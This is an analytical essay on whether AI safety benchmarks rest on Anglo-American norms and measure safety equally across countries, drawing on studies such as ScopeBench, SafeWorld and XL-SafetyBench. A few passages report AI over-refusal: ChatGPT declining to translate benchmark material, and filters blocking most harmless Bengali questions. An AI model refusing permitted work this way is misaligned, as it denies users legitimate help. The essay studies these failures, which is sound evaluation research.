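The nationality of a benchmark's makers is a poor guide to where its norms come from. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory led the work on SALAD-Bench, but they took its categories largely from American companies and merged eight existing public benchmarks.

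A company's policy is an odd sort of cultural norm. It reflects what the company's lawyers fear and what its customers will tolerate, the American public has no vote on it, and the company can change it overnight. OpenAI removed its specific rule on military uses in January 2024, and Zeng and colleagues found that the newer versions of its GPT-3.5 model refused fewer than 10% of requests in that category. AILuminate's rule on specialised advice could be an American custom, but it looks more like a precaution against lawsuits. A response about medicine or law passes if it contains a disclaimer, and raters are instructed to ignore whether the advice is correct.

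Many taxonomies contain similar categories, but this is weak evidence that the categories hold everywhere, because much of the similarity could come from copying. Vidgen and colleagues found much in common between their taxonomy and 17 others, but they had read more than 25 taxonomies before finishing their own. Other taxonomy makers also read existing taxonomies before finishing theirs.

### Datasets of everyday morality

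*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced ETHICS, a dataset for teaching models ordinary moral judgement. It has more than 130,000 examples on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote and labelled most of the short examples. The contributors were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used the readers' votes as labels and kept only posts on which nearly all voters agreed.

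Forbes, Hwang and colleagues built *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) from about 104,000 everyday situations, taken from sources including Reddit and the archive of "Dear Abby", an American newspaper advice column. Mechanical Turk workers then wrote about 292,000 rules of thumb for these situations. For example, a worker given the situation of running a blender at five in the morning might write that it is rude to make loud noises at that hour. Workers also guessed how many people would agree with each rule, but a worker in Ohio who guesses that almost everyone would agree may be thinking only of people in Ohio.

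Both datasets are Anglo-American in origin, but some items depend on local norms much more than others. Few people anywhere would defend pouring bleach into a neighbour's fish tank, while judgments about a "Dear Abby" letter on whether a mother-in-law may visit without an invitation depend much more on the reader.

### Benchmarks with other origins

Some safety benchmarks start from non-American material. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing led the work on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. *CultureConverse* (2026), a test of AI assistants for East and Southeast Asia, takes 1,500 questions from it and 2,000 from KorNAT, which covers Korean social values and common knowledge. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) describe two benchmarks built around the social and cultural risks of Southeast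 Asia, and another based on regional regulations in 14 languages. They found fewer benchmarks for African languages.

Some safety benchmarks are partly local and partly borrowed. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean benchmark that combines text and images, has one part for risks specific to Korea. The other part adapts an existing benchmark by replacing phrases and pictures with Korean ones, such as the royal tombs of the ancient kingdom of Silla. A question about vandalism at a Korean tomb may sound more natural to a Korean reader, but the norm against vandalism was already in the original benchmark.

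For *Pluralis v0.1*, teams in Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan chose the hazards themselves, starting from local law, religion and custom. But to make results comparable between countries, they first wrote the prompts in English, using fixed openings such as "Should I", and then translated them.

These projects show that not all safety benchmarks have Euro-American norms, but they are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the standard ones do. According to *Pluralis v0.1*, local benchmarks often have little effect on how companies develop their leading models, partly because each uses its own methods. For example, a Korean benchmark doesn't influence what American developers call safe if none of them run it.

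AIR-Bench is a more serious counterexample because it combines the rules of several governments, including China's. Its taxonomy comes from *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which extracted 314 specific risks from eight government regulations in the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 policies of nine companies. The paper grouped these risks into the 45 categories used in the comparison of benchmarks.

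The later steps were more American. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus drafted the prompts, people edited them, and GPT-4o judged the responses. Zeng and colleagues give an example about automated decisions. John Doe, who has a credit score of 720 and an income of $75,000, asks a bank for $50,000, and the model must decide whether he gets the loan. The rule behind this prompt reflects a concern of all three governments, but the bank is almost certainly in the United States. The researchers checked GPT-4o's judgments against those of human raters, and agreement was high, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-4o therefore applied the rules much as those raters did, but raters in Beijing might have interpreted them differently.

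Taking rules from several governments also has a drawback. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) credits AIR-Bench with being clear about whose values define harm, but objects that it does not specify what risks might arise outside official frameworks. The list cannot include a harm that no government or company has written down. This would exclude some harms to minorities whose governments ignore them, in both China and the United States.

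### Why origin does not settle validity

Even if most norms in standard evaluations come from the United States and Britain, they may still be right for everyone else, like the rule against selling fake malaria pills. Kleinman's category fallacy likewise depends on whether anyone has checked that a category is valid in the culture where it is applied, not on where the category came from.

The omissions that Zeng and colleagues found also show that a benchmark's origin is not always the best explanation for its faults. None of the three benchmarks they compared tested for automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. European, American and Chinese rules all address this risk, so a Western bias cannot explain why the makers left it out. The makers may simply have been thinking about users who make dangerous requests, and a bank clerk's question about a loan does not look dangerous.

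Where norms come from matters less if norms from different places largely agree. AIR-Bench fits rules from three governments and nine companies into one taxonomy, but that doesn't show that the rules agree, because a combined list can include items that appear in only one source. If China banned ten things and the United States banned ten others, the combined list would have 20 entries, none of them shared by both countries.

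The EU's AI Act covers 23 of the 45 categories and Anthropic's usage policy covers 31, so they share at least nine (23 + 31 − 45) and may share many more. Both documents are Western, however, so their overlap is not evidence of agreement with China. The clearest evidence of that here is the shared concern about automated decisions. But this is agreement between governments, and Chinese citizens had about as little say in their government's AI rules as Americans had in OpenAI's.

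*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) is the broadest anthropological test of whether ordinary people everywhere share moral values. It proposes that morality consists of rules for cooperation, so people everywhere should approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property.

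To test this, they took 60 societies from an archive of anthropologists' reports, choosing ones that were fairly independent of one another so that shared history would not explain the results. They searched some 600 sources for passages about the seven behaviours and recorded whether people regarded each behaviour as good or bad. People regarded the behaviour as good in 961 of the 962 cases where they could make this judgement. The exception was in Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where openly stealing from others could earn a man admiration because it showed that he was not afraid of them.

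This is strong evidence that some moral rules are not Western inventions. The societies ranged from small bands of hunters to large farming populations, and most had little connection to California. The evidence also supports several hazard categories fairly directly. Theft breaks the rule about property, and fraud breaks the rule about returning what one owes.

The study supports other categories much less. The researchers looked only for the seven behaviours their theory named, so the study can't show how far people agree about pornography, drugs or insults to religion. They also did not find evidence of all seven in every society, although the gaps may only mean that no anthropologist wrote the rule down. Most of the seven concern people's own relatives and neighbours, whereas the hate category also protects people outside the group, and a society can value loyalty and courage while despising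 outsiders. The study found no evidence against a rule protecting outsiders, but it gives the rule little support.

### Agreement on the category, disagreement on the case

Critics of Western benchmarks can accept all of this evidence and still object that people who agree hate and self-harm are bad may disagree about which cases count as either. A benchmark needs a verdict on each response, so agreement on the categories is not enough. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) reports from experience that people disagree about whether a response breaks a taxonomy's rules even when those rules are very specific, and that their verdicts vary with their language and background.

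Defamation is a simple example. AILuminate permits a damaging statement about a living person if it appears to be true, and forbids it only if it is verifiably false. American law is similar, but in Japan, publicising a true fact that damages somebody's reputation can be a crime unless it serves the public interest. Japanese and American raters could agree that defamation is wrong but rate the same true story about a neighbour's affair differently. An American model that repeated the story would pass AILuminate's test.

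Even a written rule on self-harm can be ambiguous. Some Jains, usually in old age or terminal illness, gradually give up food and water until they die, a practice known as *sallekhana*. In 2015 the high court of the Indian state of Rajasthan ruled that this was suicide, and within weeks India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling. Under AILuminate's rules, a model may not encourage suicide but may support acts "for which self-harm is not the desired result", such as smoking or extreme sports. Jains who defend *sallekhana* say its purpose is to purify the soul, not to die. A rater could therefore decide that the rules forbid a model to support the practice or that they allow it. Western countries also disagree on related questions, such as assisted dying. Doctors may legally help some patients to die in the Netherlands, but not in most American states.

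These cases resemble the old diagnosis of anorexia, a sound category whose definition included one culturally specific condition, the fear of fatness. The taxonomy by Vidgen and colleagues has a similar condition. It defines a child as anyone under 18, though they note that cultures and legal systems draw the line at different ages. That choice is easy to defend because it protects more young people than a lower age would. The truth condition in the defamation rule is harder to defend in Japan, where a true statement can still be defamatory.

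Benchmark makers can reduce the problem by choosing easy cases. Vidgen and colleagues kept to clear-cut prompts that depend little on context, such as a request for help with running an online scam. Raters in Lagos and Los Angeles would probably score most of the answers the same way. The origin of the norm hardly matters for prompts like this, and critics who conclude that a score is wrong because the benchmark's author is American are judging too quickly.

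This method removes the hard cases from the test. *Pluralis v0.1* criticizes global benchmarks for filtering out regional disagreements to keep a consensus. The filter would probably remove a question about *sallekhana*, since the raters would not agree on it. A model could then give a bad answer to every Jain who asked about the practice, by encouraging a depressed young man to undertake it or by treating a dying woman's religious vow as a medical emergency, and its safety score would stay the same.

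## Which norms are marked as local and which pass as general

AI safety datasets only partly follow the pattern of labelling non-Western norms as local and treating Western ones as general. Researchers who sort norms into universal and local do label some Western norms as local, whereas DSM-IV's editors rarely labelled Western syndromes as culture-bound. But in ScopeBench, which goes furthest in this sorting, nearly half of the "universal" norms come from two Anglo-American datasets of everyday moral judgements. ScopeBench's universal list had no comparable source of everyday judgements from Indonesia or Kenya.

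Linguists call a default term unmarked, and call a term marked when speakers add something to the default for a case they regard as special. *Lion* is unmarked and can mean either a male or any member of the species. *Lioness* is marked, because it has an extra ending and refers only to females.

DSM-IV marked koro as culture-bound but not anorexia nervosa. Similarly, a dataset marks a norm as local if it ties the norm to a place. To show the same pattern in AI evaluations, one has to find both norms labelled as Indonesian and comparable American norms without a label. AILuminate provides little evidence because it applies the same rules everywhere and marks nothing as local. Datasets that sort norms or harms by place are better evidence.

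### Global and local harms

For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write prompts that might draw a harmful answer from a model. The resulting Aya red-teaming dataset has 7,419 prompts. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.) These speakers also labelled each harm "global" or "local", and chose "local" for about a third of them.

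People writing in English gave the local label to 42% of their prompts and those writing in French to 45%, compared with 34% in Hindi and 19% in Arabic. Only the Filipino writers used it more, at 49%. If Western harms passed as general, we would expect the English and French writers to have used it least.

These figures are weak evidence against the labelling claim. The writers labelled their own prompts, and according to the instructions, many had answered this question incorrectly, so the groups may have understood it differently. A local label on an English prompt also does not always mark a norm of an English-speaking country. The paper's English example is an offensive remark about Malaysian girls, whereas its French example asks for ways to discredit the French police and cut their funding.

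The label also mixes two questions. On their form, the writers marked whether a prompt was harmful only in specific cultures. A question about consuming marijuana was local by that test, because many countries allow the drug. The paper, however, defines the label by what a reader has to know to see the harm. Its example is a Filipino prompt about why the Badjao, an Indigenous people of the Philippines, should not get an education. Few readers abroad would recognise the name, but denying people schooling because of their ethnicity is wrong in other countries too. In psychiatrists' terms, this harm has a universal core and a local form, and the label describes only the form.

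A harm that takes an American form can be classed as global rather than local. The paper's example of a global harm is a Spanish prompt about suicide with Tide Pods, an American brand of laundry capsule, while its examples of local harm include a prompt about suicide by *seppuku*, a samurai ritual. Similarly, a request to list races inferior to "Caucasian", a word used for white people mainly in the United States, appears under global harm, while a prompt about threatening Dalits until they leave school appears under local harm. The harm is much the same within each pair, but only the Asian version is marked as local. Kleinman complained of this pattern, though four published examples do not show how common it is among thousands of prompts.

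The local label did not lower a harm's standing, though a place in DSM-IV's appendix may have lowered a syndrome's. Aakanksha and colleagues started their safety training data from 50 global and 50 local prompts per language. In one experiment, training on local examples alone cut a model's harmful answers to global prompts by 78%, while training on global examples alone cut them by 66%. Other testers can leave out the local harms, because PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for testing AI systems, has a setting that loads only one kind of prompt. By default, it loads both kinds, but only in English.

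### A country for every norm

In *SafeWorld*, Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) marked every norm as belonging to a country, or to a region or ethnic group within one. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo for 100 distinctive norms and laws for each of the 50 most populous countries, and then for regional variations. AI models checked the answers, one of them by searching the web. Three people from the relevant country then reviewed each cultural norm, but the researchers lacked the budget for human checks of the laws. The finished collection has 7,447 cultural norms and 6,652 laws and policies. It includes, for example, the offence caused by giving someone a green hat in China and the ban on killing cows that applies in most of India but not in West Bengal.

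The United States had the same quota as Nigeria or Bangladesh, so its rules appear as one country's rules. The final set leans slightly towards non-Western countries because reviewers there confirmed more of the model's suggestions. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 benchmarks and objected, among other things, to treating countries as cultures. SafeWorld's regional and ethnic variations partly address this objection, although GPT-4-turbo supplied those too.

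SafeWorld can record that a norm holds in a particular place, but not that it holds everywhere. Yin and colleagues mention the legal ages for drinking and marriage as rules that vary between regions. Whether people may drink at 18 or at 21 is plausibly a local matter, but many people would say that a law allowing a girl of 12 to marry is wrong wherever it is in force. SafeWorld cannot account for that view because it defines legal safety as following each government's policies. The purely local model of mental illness had a similar flaw, since it treated even dementia as local.

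SafeWorld still applies one universal rule, that models should refuse when a user from any country asks them to compare cultures' rules or impose one group's rules on another. In a survey conducted before the rule was adopted, 11 of 21 people from eight countries said they would want all three kinds of response on offer, including this refusal. Someone who thinks outsiders should criticise child marriage would not regard the rule as neutral.

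### How ScopeBench sorted its norms

Liang and colleagues built ScopeBench to record whether a norm binds everyone or only the members of one culture, which SafeWorld does not record. It contains 975 "universal" norms and 2,348 "specific" ones. The specific norms cover 49 countries and come from a survey of residents and existing collections, including SafeWorld, while the universal norms come from other sources.

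| Source of the universal norms | Number |
|---|---|
| ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101 | 446 |
| Other safety benchmarks and guidelines | 201 |
| Human-rights instruments and international law | 176 |
| Medical ethics standards | 100 |
| Psychologists' theories of values | 52 |

ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101 supply 46% of Liang and colleagues' list of universal norms, more than twice the share from human-rights instruments. They call both datasets "cross-cultural", although both are Anglo-American in origin. But AlKhamissi and colleagues count Social Chemistry 101 among their benchmarks of culture, rather than as a source of universal norms.

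AILuminate supplied another 19 universal norms, but its makers' caveat about American norms did not follow them onto the universal list.

The researchers first assigned each candidate norm to a universal or a specific list according to its source. Judgements from Social Chemistry 101 started out as universal, and those from Indonesian residents started out as specific. Three reviewers then saw each norm with its source and proposed label, and said whether they agreed. If fewer than two agreed, the researchers discarded the norm. Reviewers could therefore remove a mislabelled norm but not move it to the other list.

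The researchers also deleted specific norms that largely repeated universal ones. If an Indonesian resident had written that people should not steal from their neighbours, and ETHICS contained the same rule, the researchers would have kept only the ETHICS version. This is a sensible way to remove duplicates, but it means Indonesian norms appear in the dataset only where they differ from the universal list.

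The category names follow the same division. All 1,750 norms in the category "custom" are specific, as are all those on religion and etiquette, while 689 of the 821 "social norms" are universal. The difference may come from the norms themselves, or partly from where researchers collected them.

Other facts about ScopeBench fit the labelling claim poorly. Its specific norms include 197 from six Western countries, 40 of them from the United States. The American number is close to the average of 41 for the 48 countries other than Indonesia, which is an outlier with 388. Britain and Canada have none, even though people in both countries helped to make ETHICS.

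The review removed 1,022 of 4,345 candidates, nearly a quarter. The doubtful cases were often customs of hospitality or respect for family, where a widely shared value takes a local form. In a separate check, two people labelled 50 norms from each list without seeing the original labels, and a third settled their disagreements. The final labels matched ScopeBench's for 94 of the 100 norms.

Most of the universal norms therefore look universal to a careful reader, whatever their origin. But two readers cannot represent 49 countries, and most of the doubt concerned the universal list. The original reviewers split two to one on 7% of the universal norms that survived, but on less than 1% of the specific ones. The labelling claim is therefore a better criticism of how ScopeBench's makers sorted the norms than of the final labels.

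### Inflation and deflation

In Liang and colleagues' terms, a model shows scope inflation when it treats a specific norm as universal, and scope deflation when it treats a universal norm as specific. In China, people avoid standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice because it recalls a funeral rite. A model would inflate the scope of that norm if it told an Australian never to do this at home, and it would deflate the scope of a universal norm if it called the ban on torture a Western custom.

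They tested 21 models in English on four tasks, with very different results.

| Task | Inflation | Deflation |
|---|---|---|
| Label a norm universal or specific | 1–8% | 0.2–70% |
| Pick a norm's origin from four countries, "universal" and "none of the above" | 2–13% | 1–22% |
| Say whether a norm belongs to a country, one country at a time | 3–33% | under 2% |
| Judge a statement that gets a norm's scope wrong | 2–17% | 44–87% |

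On the first task, Meta's Llama 4 Scout deflated almost none of the universal norms, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 deflated 70%, and three Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba deflated about half.

GPT-4.1 called roughly 680 of the 975 universal norms local. This high rate of deflation is hard to reconcile with the simple account that models absorb Western norms and impose them on everyone. A model like that should rarely do this, especially with norms from an American dataset. If GPT-4.1 was at fault, it was too ready to treat moral rules as specific to a culture.

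Some of this deflation may not be a fault. If a rule of thumb from an American advice column is not universal, a model that calls it specific is more accurate than the label. Liang and colleagues do not break the errors down by source, but 17 of the 21 models deflated fewer norms than the 446 that came from ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101, so all of their errors could be in those two datasets. GPT-4.1 deflated so many that at least 236 must have come from the other 529 norms, which include those on human rights and medical ethics.

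A low inflation rate also doesn't show that a model avoids imposing Western norms. The paper doesn't report inflation rates by country, and American norms make up a tiny part of the specific list. A model that labeled all 40 American norms universal and made no other mistake of this kind would have an inflation rate of 1.7%, lower than the rates of 19 of the 21 models. A proper test would compare a model's inflation rate for American norms with its rate for norms from another country, such as Indonesia.

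The results also depend heavily on how the researchers posed the question. Meta's three Llama models deflated less than 1% of universal norms when they only had to choose a label, but about 18% when the option "universal" was listed with four country names. A model may also lean the other way when it writes norms instead of classifying them. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) asked the older GPT-4 to reason about the norms in stories from different cultures. It produced norms that were not necessarily wrong, but were significantly less culture-specific.

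The results reversed most when the models judged one country at a time. For each specific norm, the researchers asked separately about its country of origin, another country in the same region and two countries farther away. They counted a norm as inflated if the model answered yes for any country other than the country of origin. By this measure, Llama 4 Maverick inflated 33% of the specific norms, and every model inflated more than it deflated.

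"Inflation" is a misleading name for this error. People in both Japan and South Korea take off their shoes at the door. If a Japanese resident supplied that norm and a model attributed it to South Korea too, the answer would count as inflation, even though the model hadn't applied the norm to a distant country such as Brazil. All 21 models made this error more often with the country from the same region than with the two distant ones, which is consistent with some answers marked wrong being true. But human testers made it on only 8% of a sample of norms, so the Llama models probably did answer yes too readily.

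A model can also do well on this measure by answering no to nearly everything. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest inflation rate, 3%, but it missed the correct country for 78% of the specific norms.

### Widespread or binding

ScopeBench uses "universal" in two senses. In the dataset, a universal norm is one that binds everyone, whatever their culture, so the label concerns what people ought to do. The instructions given to the models for the first task described it as a norm that "applies broadly across most human societies", which concerns the norms most societies have. The form for the human reviewers also used this second sense.

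A norm can bind everyone without being widespread. The United Nations convention on discrimination against women, which supplied 22 of the universal norms, gives a wife the same right as her husband to choose a family name. A supporter of the convention may believe that this right binds every state while knowing that many societies have not recognised it. If asked whether the norm applies broadly across most societies, that person could truthfully say no. A model could too, but ScopeBench would score its answer as deflation. Conversely, giving children their father's surname is very common, yet few people think that every family must do it.

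This ambiguity probably explains only part of the deflation. The two people who relabelled 100 norms followed the same wording as the models, and their final answers differed from the dataset on only six. Even if all six were universal norms, the relabellers' deflation rate would be 12%. Nine of the 21 models matched or beat that rate, so rates of 50% or 70% need further explanation. This comparison may understate the effect of the ambiguity, though, because a random sample of 50 universal norms would include only about nine from human-rights instruments, where the two senses are most likely to differ.

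The fourth task has a related weakness. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rewrote each universal norm as a plausible statement presenting it as one culture's own, and the models had to say whether the statement was accurate. They accepted it or corrected it wrongly in 44% to 87% of cases, and the researchers counted all of these responses as harmful. Some statements may have been plainly false, such as a claim that only Norwegians disapprove of torture. But a statement that Norwegian culture strongly disapproves of torture would be true, and a model would be right to call it accurate.

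Two further judging models gave largely the same marks as GPT-5.5, but this does not remove the problem, because all three were told that the statement contained an error. The Llama models' results also suggest that some of the statements were literally true. These models labelled over 99% of the universal norms correctly in the first task, yet failed on more than 70% of the statements made from the same norms. A model can consistently label a norm as universal and agree that it holds in Norway.

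Statements that everyone must follow some local custom are more clearly false, and the models accepted or wrongly corrected only 2% to 17% of them. This is ScopeBench's most direct evidence that models seldom endorse imposing one culture's norms on everyone else, but again the paper gives no separate figure for American norms.

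## Whether the tests measure safety equally well across countries

A model that scores well on a safety benchmark is often less safe in Jakarta than in Chicago, which matters more to a user in Jakarta than whether the benchmark labels Indonesian norms as local. Leading models overlook many more local sensitivities outside the United States than inside it, and they do about as badly in Western Europe as in Asia and the Middle East. Weak language ability explains some failures, but probably not most of this gap. Few researchers have run the checks that would show how far off any particular benchmark's score is.

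### What equal measurement requires

A test has measurement invariance if a score means the same thing in every group tested. According to *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, which concerns an intelligence test for children, a test should show a difference between people only if they differ in the attribute it measures. Suppose a maths exam written in England asks pupils to work out a cricketer's batting average. An American pupil who is as good at maths as the English pupils may get the question wrong because they don't know the rules of cricket, and the exam would then underrate their maths ability.

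Researchers who compare values or attitudes between countries have the same problem. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) explains that such comparisons mean little unless the questionnaire works the same way in each group. Two people with the same attitude must have the same chance of giving each answer, wherever they live, though the groups' averages may still differ.

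In AI safety, the model takes the test, and the groups being compared are the people who will use it. A safety score has measurement invariance if 95% means the same level of safety in Lagos as in Los Angeles. A developer who assumes this without checking makes much the same mistake as a psychiatrist who commits the category fallacy.

A test measures safety unequally across countries if it hides a real difference in how a model behaves or shows one that does not exist. Different scores alone do not show that a test is faulty, because a model may really behave worse in Hindi than in English, and a working test should detect that.

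### Missing harms, false alarms and altered questions

A safety score can mislead when the test leaves out harms that matter in a particular country or gives them too little weight. A benchmark might have 1,000 prompts, 900 about general harms such as fraud and 100 about harms specific to Indonesia. A model that failed 5% of the general prompts (45) and 50% of the Indonesian ones (50) would look fairly safe, with an overall failure rate of 9.5%.

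Suppose 90% of a safety test's prompts are general and 10% are about local matters in Indonesia. Model A fails 5% of the general prompts and 50% of the Indonesian ones, while Model B fails 9.5% of each, so both fail 9.5% overall. But if half of an Indonesian user's risky requests are about local matters, Model A will fail 27.5% of all that user's risky requests and Model B only 9.5%. Leaving the Indonesian prompts out of the test would make the comparison more misleading, because Model A would then fail only 5% and look safer than Model B.

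Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them safety benchmarks, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (*Journal of Online Trust and Safety*). They graded each benchmark from 0 to 2 on up to nine features. For local harm categories, a benchmark scored 0 if its makers had applied a Western taxonomy everywhere and 2 if they had derived the categories locally. The safety benchmarks averaged 0.81.

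IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark in the review, has seven categories that are missing from the general MLCommons taxonomy. They are specific to Indonesia and include regional separatism, supernatural beliefs and misinterpretations of Pancasila, the state's founding philosophy.

These grades depend on the grader's judgement. When the second author regraded 12 of the benchmarks, the two authors gave the same grade only 51% of the time, though they agreed most often on local harm categories. The grades also describe how the benchmarks were built, so they do not measure how many failures a benchmark misses when it lacks a category.

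Tests can also go wrong by treating harmless local speech as harmful, or by overlooking models and filters that do so. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks did not address this error, and only five measured it systematically. One of those five benchmarks tested filters that block unusually worded text on the assumption that attackers write strangely. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless questions that mixed languages.

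Counting only one kind of error can reverse a comparison between languages. Mustafa and Wu cite a benchmark on which Anthropic's Claude complied with harmful requests less often in Arabic and Thai than in English, but also treated harmless ones as dangerous more often. A tester who counted only harmful compliance would conclude that Claude is safer in Arabic than in English and miss that it is also less useful in Arabic.

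Translation can alter the questions. LinguaSafe, another benchmark in the review, started with machine translations that had an error rate of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay. After other models and human reviewers revised the text, the rates fell to 12% and 3%. SafetyBench first used ChatGPT for translation, but switched to a different translator because ChatGPT sometimes refused to translate unsafe material or toned the answers down.

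Even an accurate translation can make a question easier or harder. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models the same maths problems in 11 languages and the same general-knowledge questions in seven. They used a standard statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), where *a* is the test-taker's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%.

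After the researchers allowed for some languages being harder overall, on average 48.3% of the maths problems and 31.8% of the general-knowledge questions were still significantly easier or harder than in English. If the test worked the same way in every language, each question's difficulty would have stayed the same. For a question that a model had a 50% chance of answering correctly, that chance typically changed by about 22 percentage points.

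These changes partly cancel out over a whole test. When Dhar and colleagues picked half of the maths problems by their difficulty in one language, that half ranked models in another language almost exactly as the full test did. Rankings may therefore change less in translation than individual scores. The study covered only fairly small models, and arithmetic involves no social norms, so the results show how much translation alone can affect a test but don't measure its effect on safety benchmarks.

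Machine translation can also make models' performance look more even across languages than it is. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), 25 models answered the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by an AI model. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, they scored 91.2% in English, 81.2% on the human translations and 87.1% on the AI translations, which thus hid more than half of the gap with English. The paper suggests that AI translations are easier for models because they stay closer to the English original than a person's wording would. Swahili speakers' own questions are not translated from English, so scores on AI translations may overstate how well models handle them.

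### Everyday requests with a hidden sensitivity

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed tests of local harms, with 5,500 test cases across ten countries. One part measures how well models resist misuse. It covers 25 harm subcategories shared by all ten countries, such as election disinformation, and 25 more for each country, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large lump-sum deposit that many South Korean tenants pay instead of rent. The ten leading models tested differed greatly in how well they resisted misuse, but on average they did only about one percentage point worse on the country-specific harms than on the shared ones.

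This small difference suggests that missing categories may distort misuse scores less than critics fear. But the shared prompts included local details, such as the names of banks, so they were harder than simple translations of American prompts.

The other part of the benchmark covers customs and laws that a visitor might break by accident. Giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you present is a mistake in France, where people associate them with death, and many people in Türkiye consider it disrespectful to throw bread away. The researchers hid each sensitivity in a longer everyday request. For example, a user in Türkiye might ask for help cleaning up after a large party and mention in passing that the leftover bread will go in the bin. The model passes if its response shows that it detected the problem.

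Each country has 20 sensitivities, five of them legal, and each sensitivity has five requests. An OpenAI model searched the web for candidate sensitivities, and two native speakers per country chose the final ones, partly by how much offence a violation would cause. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote the requests, and the native speakers picked the best. The table gives the average share of sensitivities that the ten models detected. It also gives their average accuracy on a general exam in each language, as a rough measure of how well they handle that language.

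| Country and language | Sensitivities noticed | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| United States (English) | 69.5% | 89.2% |
| South Korea (Korean) | 59.8% | 84.4% |
| Indonesia (Indonesian) | 52.9% | 85.3% |
| Germany (German) | 51.6% | 86.2% |
| Japan (Japanese) | 51.5% | 85.8% |
| Spain (Spanish) | 47.2% | 87.7% |
| France (French) | 46.1% | 86.0% |
| United Arab Emirates (Arabic) | 44.1% | 84.7% |
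| Türkiye (Turkish) | 38.5% | 84.5% |
| India (Hindi) | 37.7% | 84.9% |

The United States scores more than 20 points above both the three Western European countries, which average 48.3%, and the six countries in Asia and the Middle East, which average 47.4%. France and Spain score below South Korea, Indonesia and Japan. The divide therefore seems to separate the United States from these countries more than the West from the rest. The benchmark does not include Britain or Australia, however, so the divide could also be between English and other languages.

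A developer's home country makes little difference to how well its model identifies that country's sensitivities. Mistral Large 3, from a French company, identified 11% of the French sensitivities and 32% of the American ones. Eight of the ten models did best on American sensitivities, and the other two did best on South Korean ones.

### How far to trust the country scores

*XL-SafetyBench* has not shown measurement invariance between the countries it covers. Each country has its own list of customs, so the American and Indian requests are two different tests. The native speakers ranked customs by how offensive it would be to break them, not by how well known they are. If the American list contained more familiar customs, models would score higher on it even if they knew both countries equally well. The score difference between the United States and India equals about six of the 20 customs,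 so a different selection could change it noticeably.

Using models to write the test could bias the results too. A custom that no website mentions was unlikely to get onto the list, so the benchmark may miss the customs that models know least about. This would make the models look better than they are, especially in countries with less written about them online. Claude Opus 4.6, which helped write the test, also took it and came second with 72.7%, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 76.1%.

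The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Every request contains a sensitivity, so a model that added a warning about local customs to every answer could score very well while annoying most of its users. The score also gives a badly chosen gift the same weight as a legal risk, although the gift is only embarrassing and breaking a blasphemy law or a restriction on photography could lead to an arrest. Models detected 56.3% of the legal problems but only 31.5% of the symbolic taboos, such as unlucky colours and numbers.

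Much of the problem is that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. They identified the issue in 83.2% of cases when a short request was only about the sensitive act, but in only 49.9% when the same act was one detail in a longer task. All ten models did worse on the longer tasks, but by very different amounts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 84.9% to 64.4%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 from 83.9% to 25.4%.

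Choi and colleagues do not attribute the whole drop to one cause, because the short and long requests differ in length and framing as well as in how well they hide the problem. Still, a benchmark of short, direct questions would greatly overestimate how often these models warn people in ordinary use, and it would make GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 look almost identical. This fault has nothing to do with Western norms. The averages combine all ten countries, so they don't show whether models know fewer Indian customs or just overlook them more often.

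### Whether weak language ability explains the gaps

Choi and colleagues used one language for each country, so India's low score might only mean that models handle Hindi badly. If so, an American safety score would still mislead Indian users, but the comparison with psychiatry would be much weaker, because Kleinman's complaint was about categories, not poor interpreters. Developers could then address the problem by training models on more Hindi, without changing the norms.

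The exam results are evidence against poor language ability as the main cause. The models did slightly worse in Korean than in Hindi, yet noticed 59.8% of the Korean sensitivities and only 37.7% of the Indian ones. Across the nine languages other than English, exam accuracy and the share of sensitivities noticed are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.1. Nine languages are too few for a precise estimate, but the correlation should be much stronger if language ability were the main cause.

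The researchers also tested the models with English versions of the requests for seven of the countries, and the average score barely changed. The models did better in English for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, but by no more than 4.2 points, and slightly worse for France, Germany and Spain. So even in English, the Indian score would stay below 42%, at least 27 points behind the American one.

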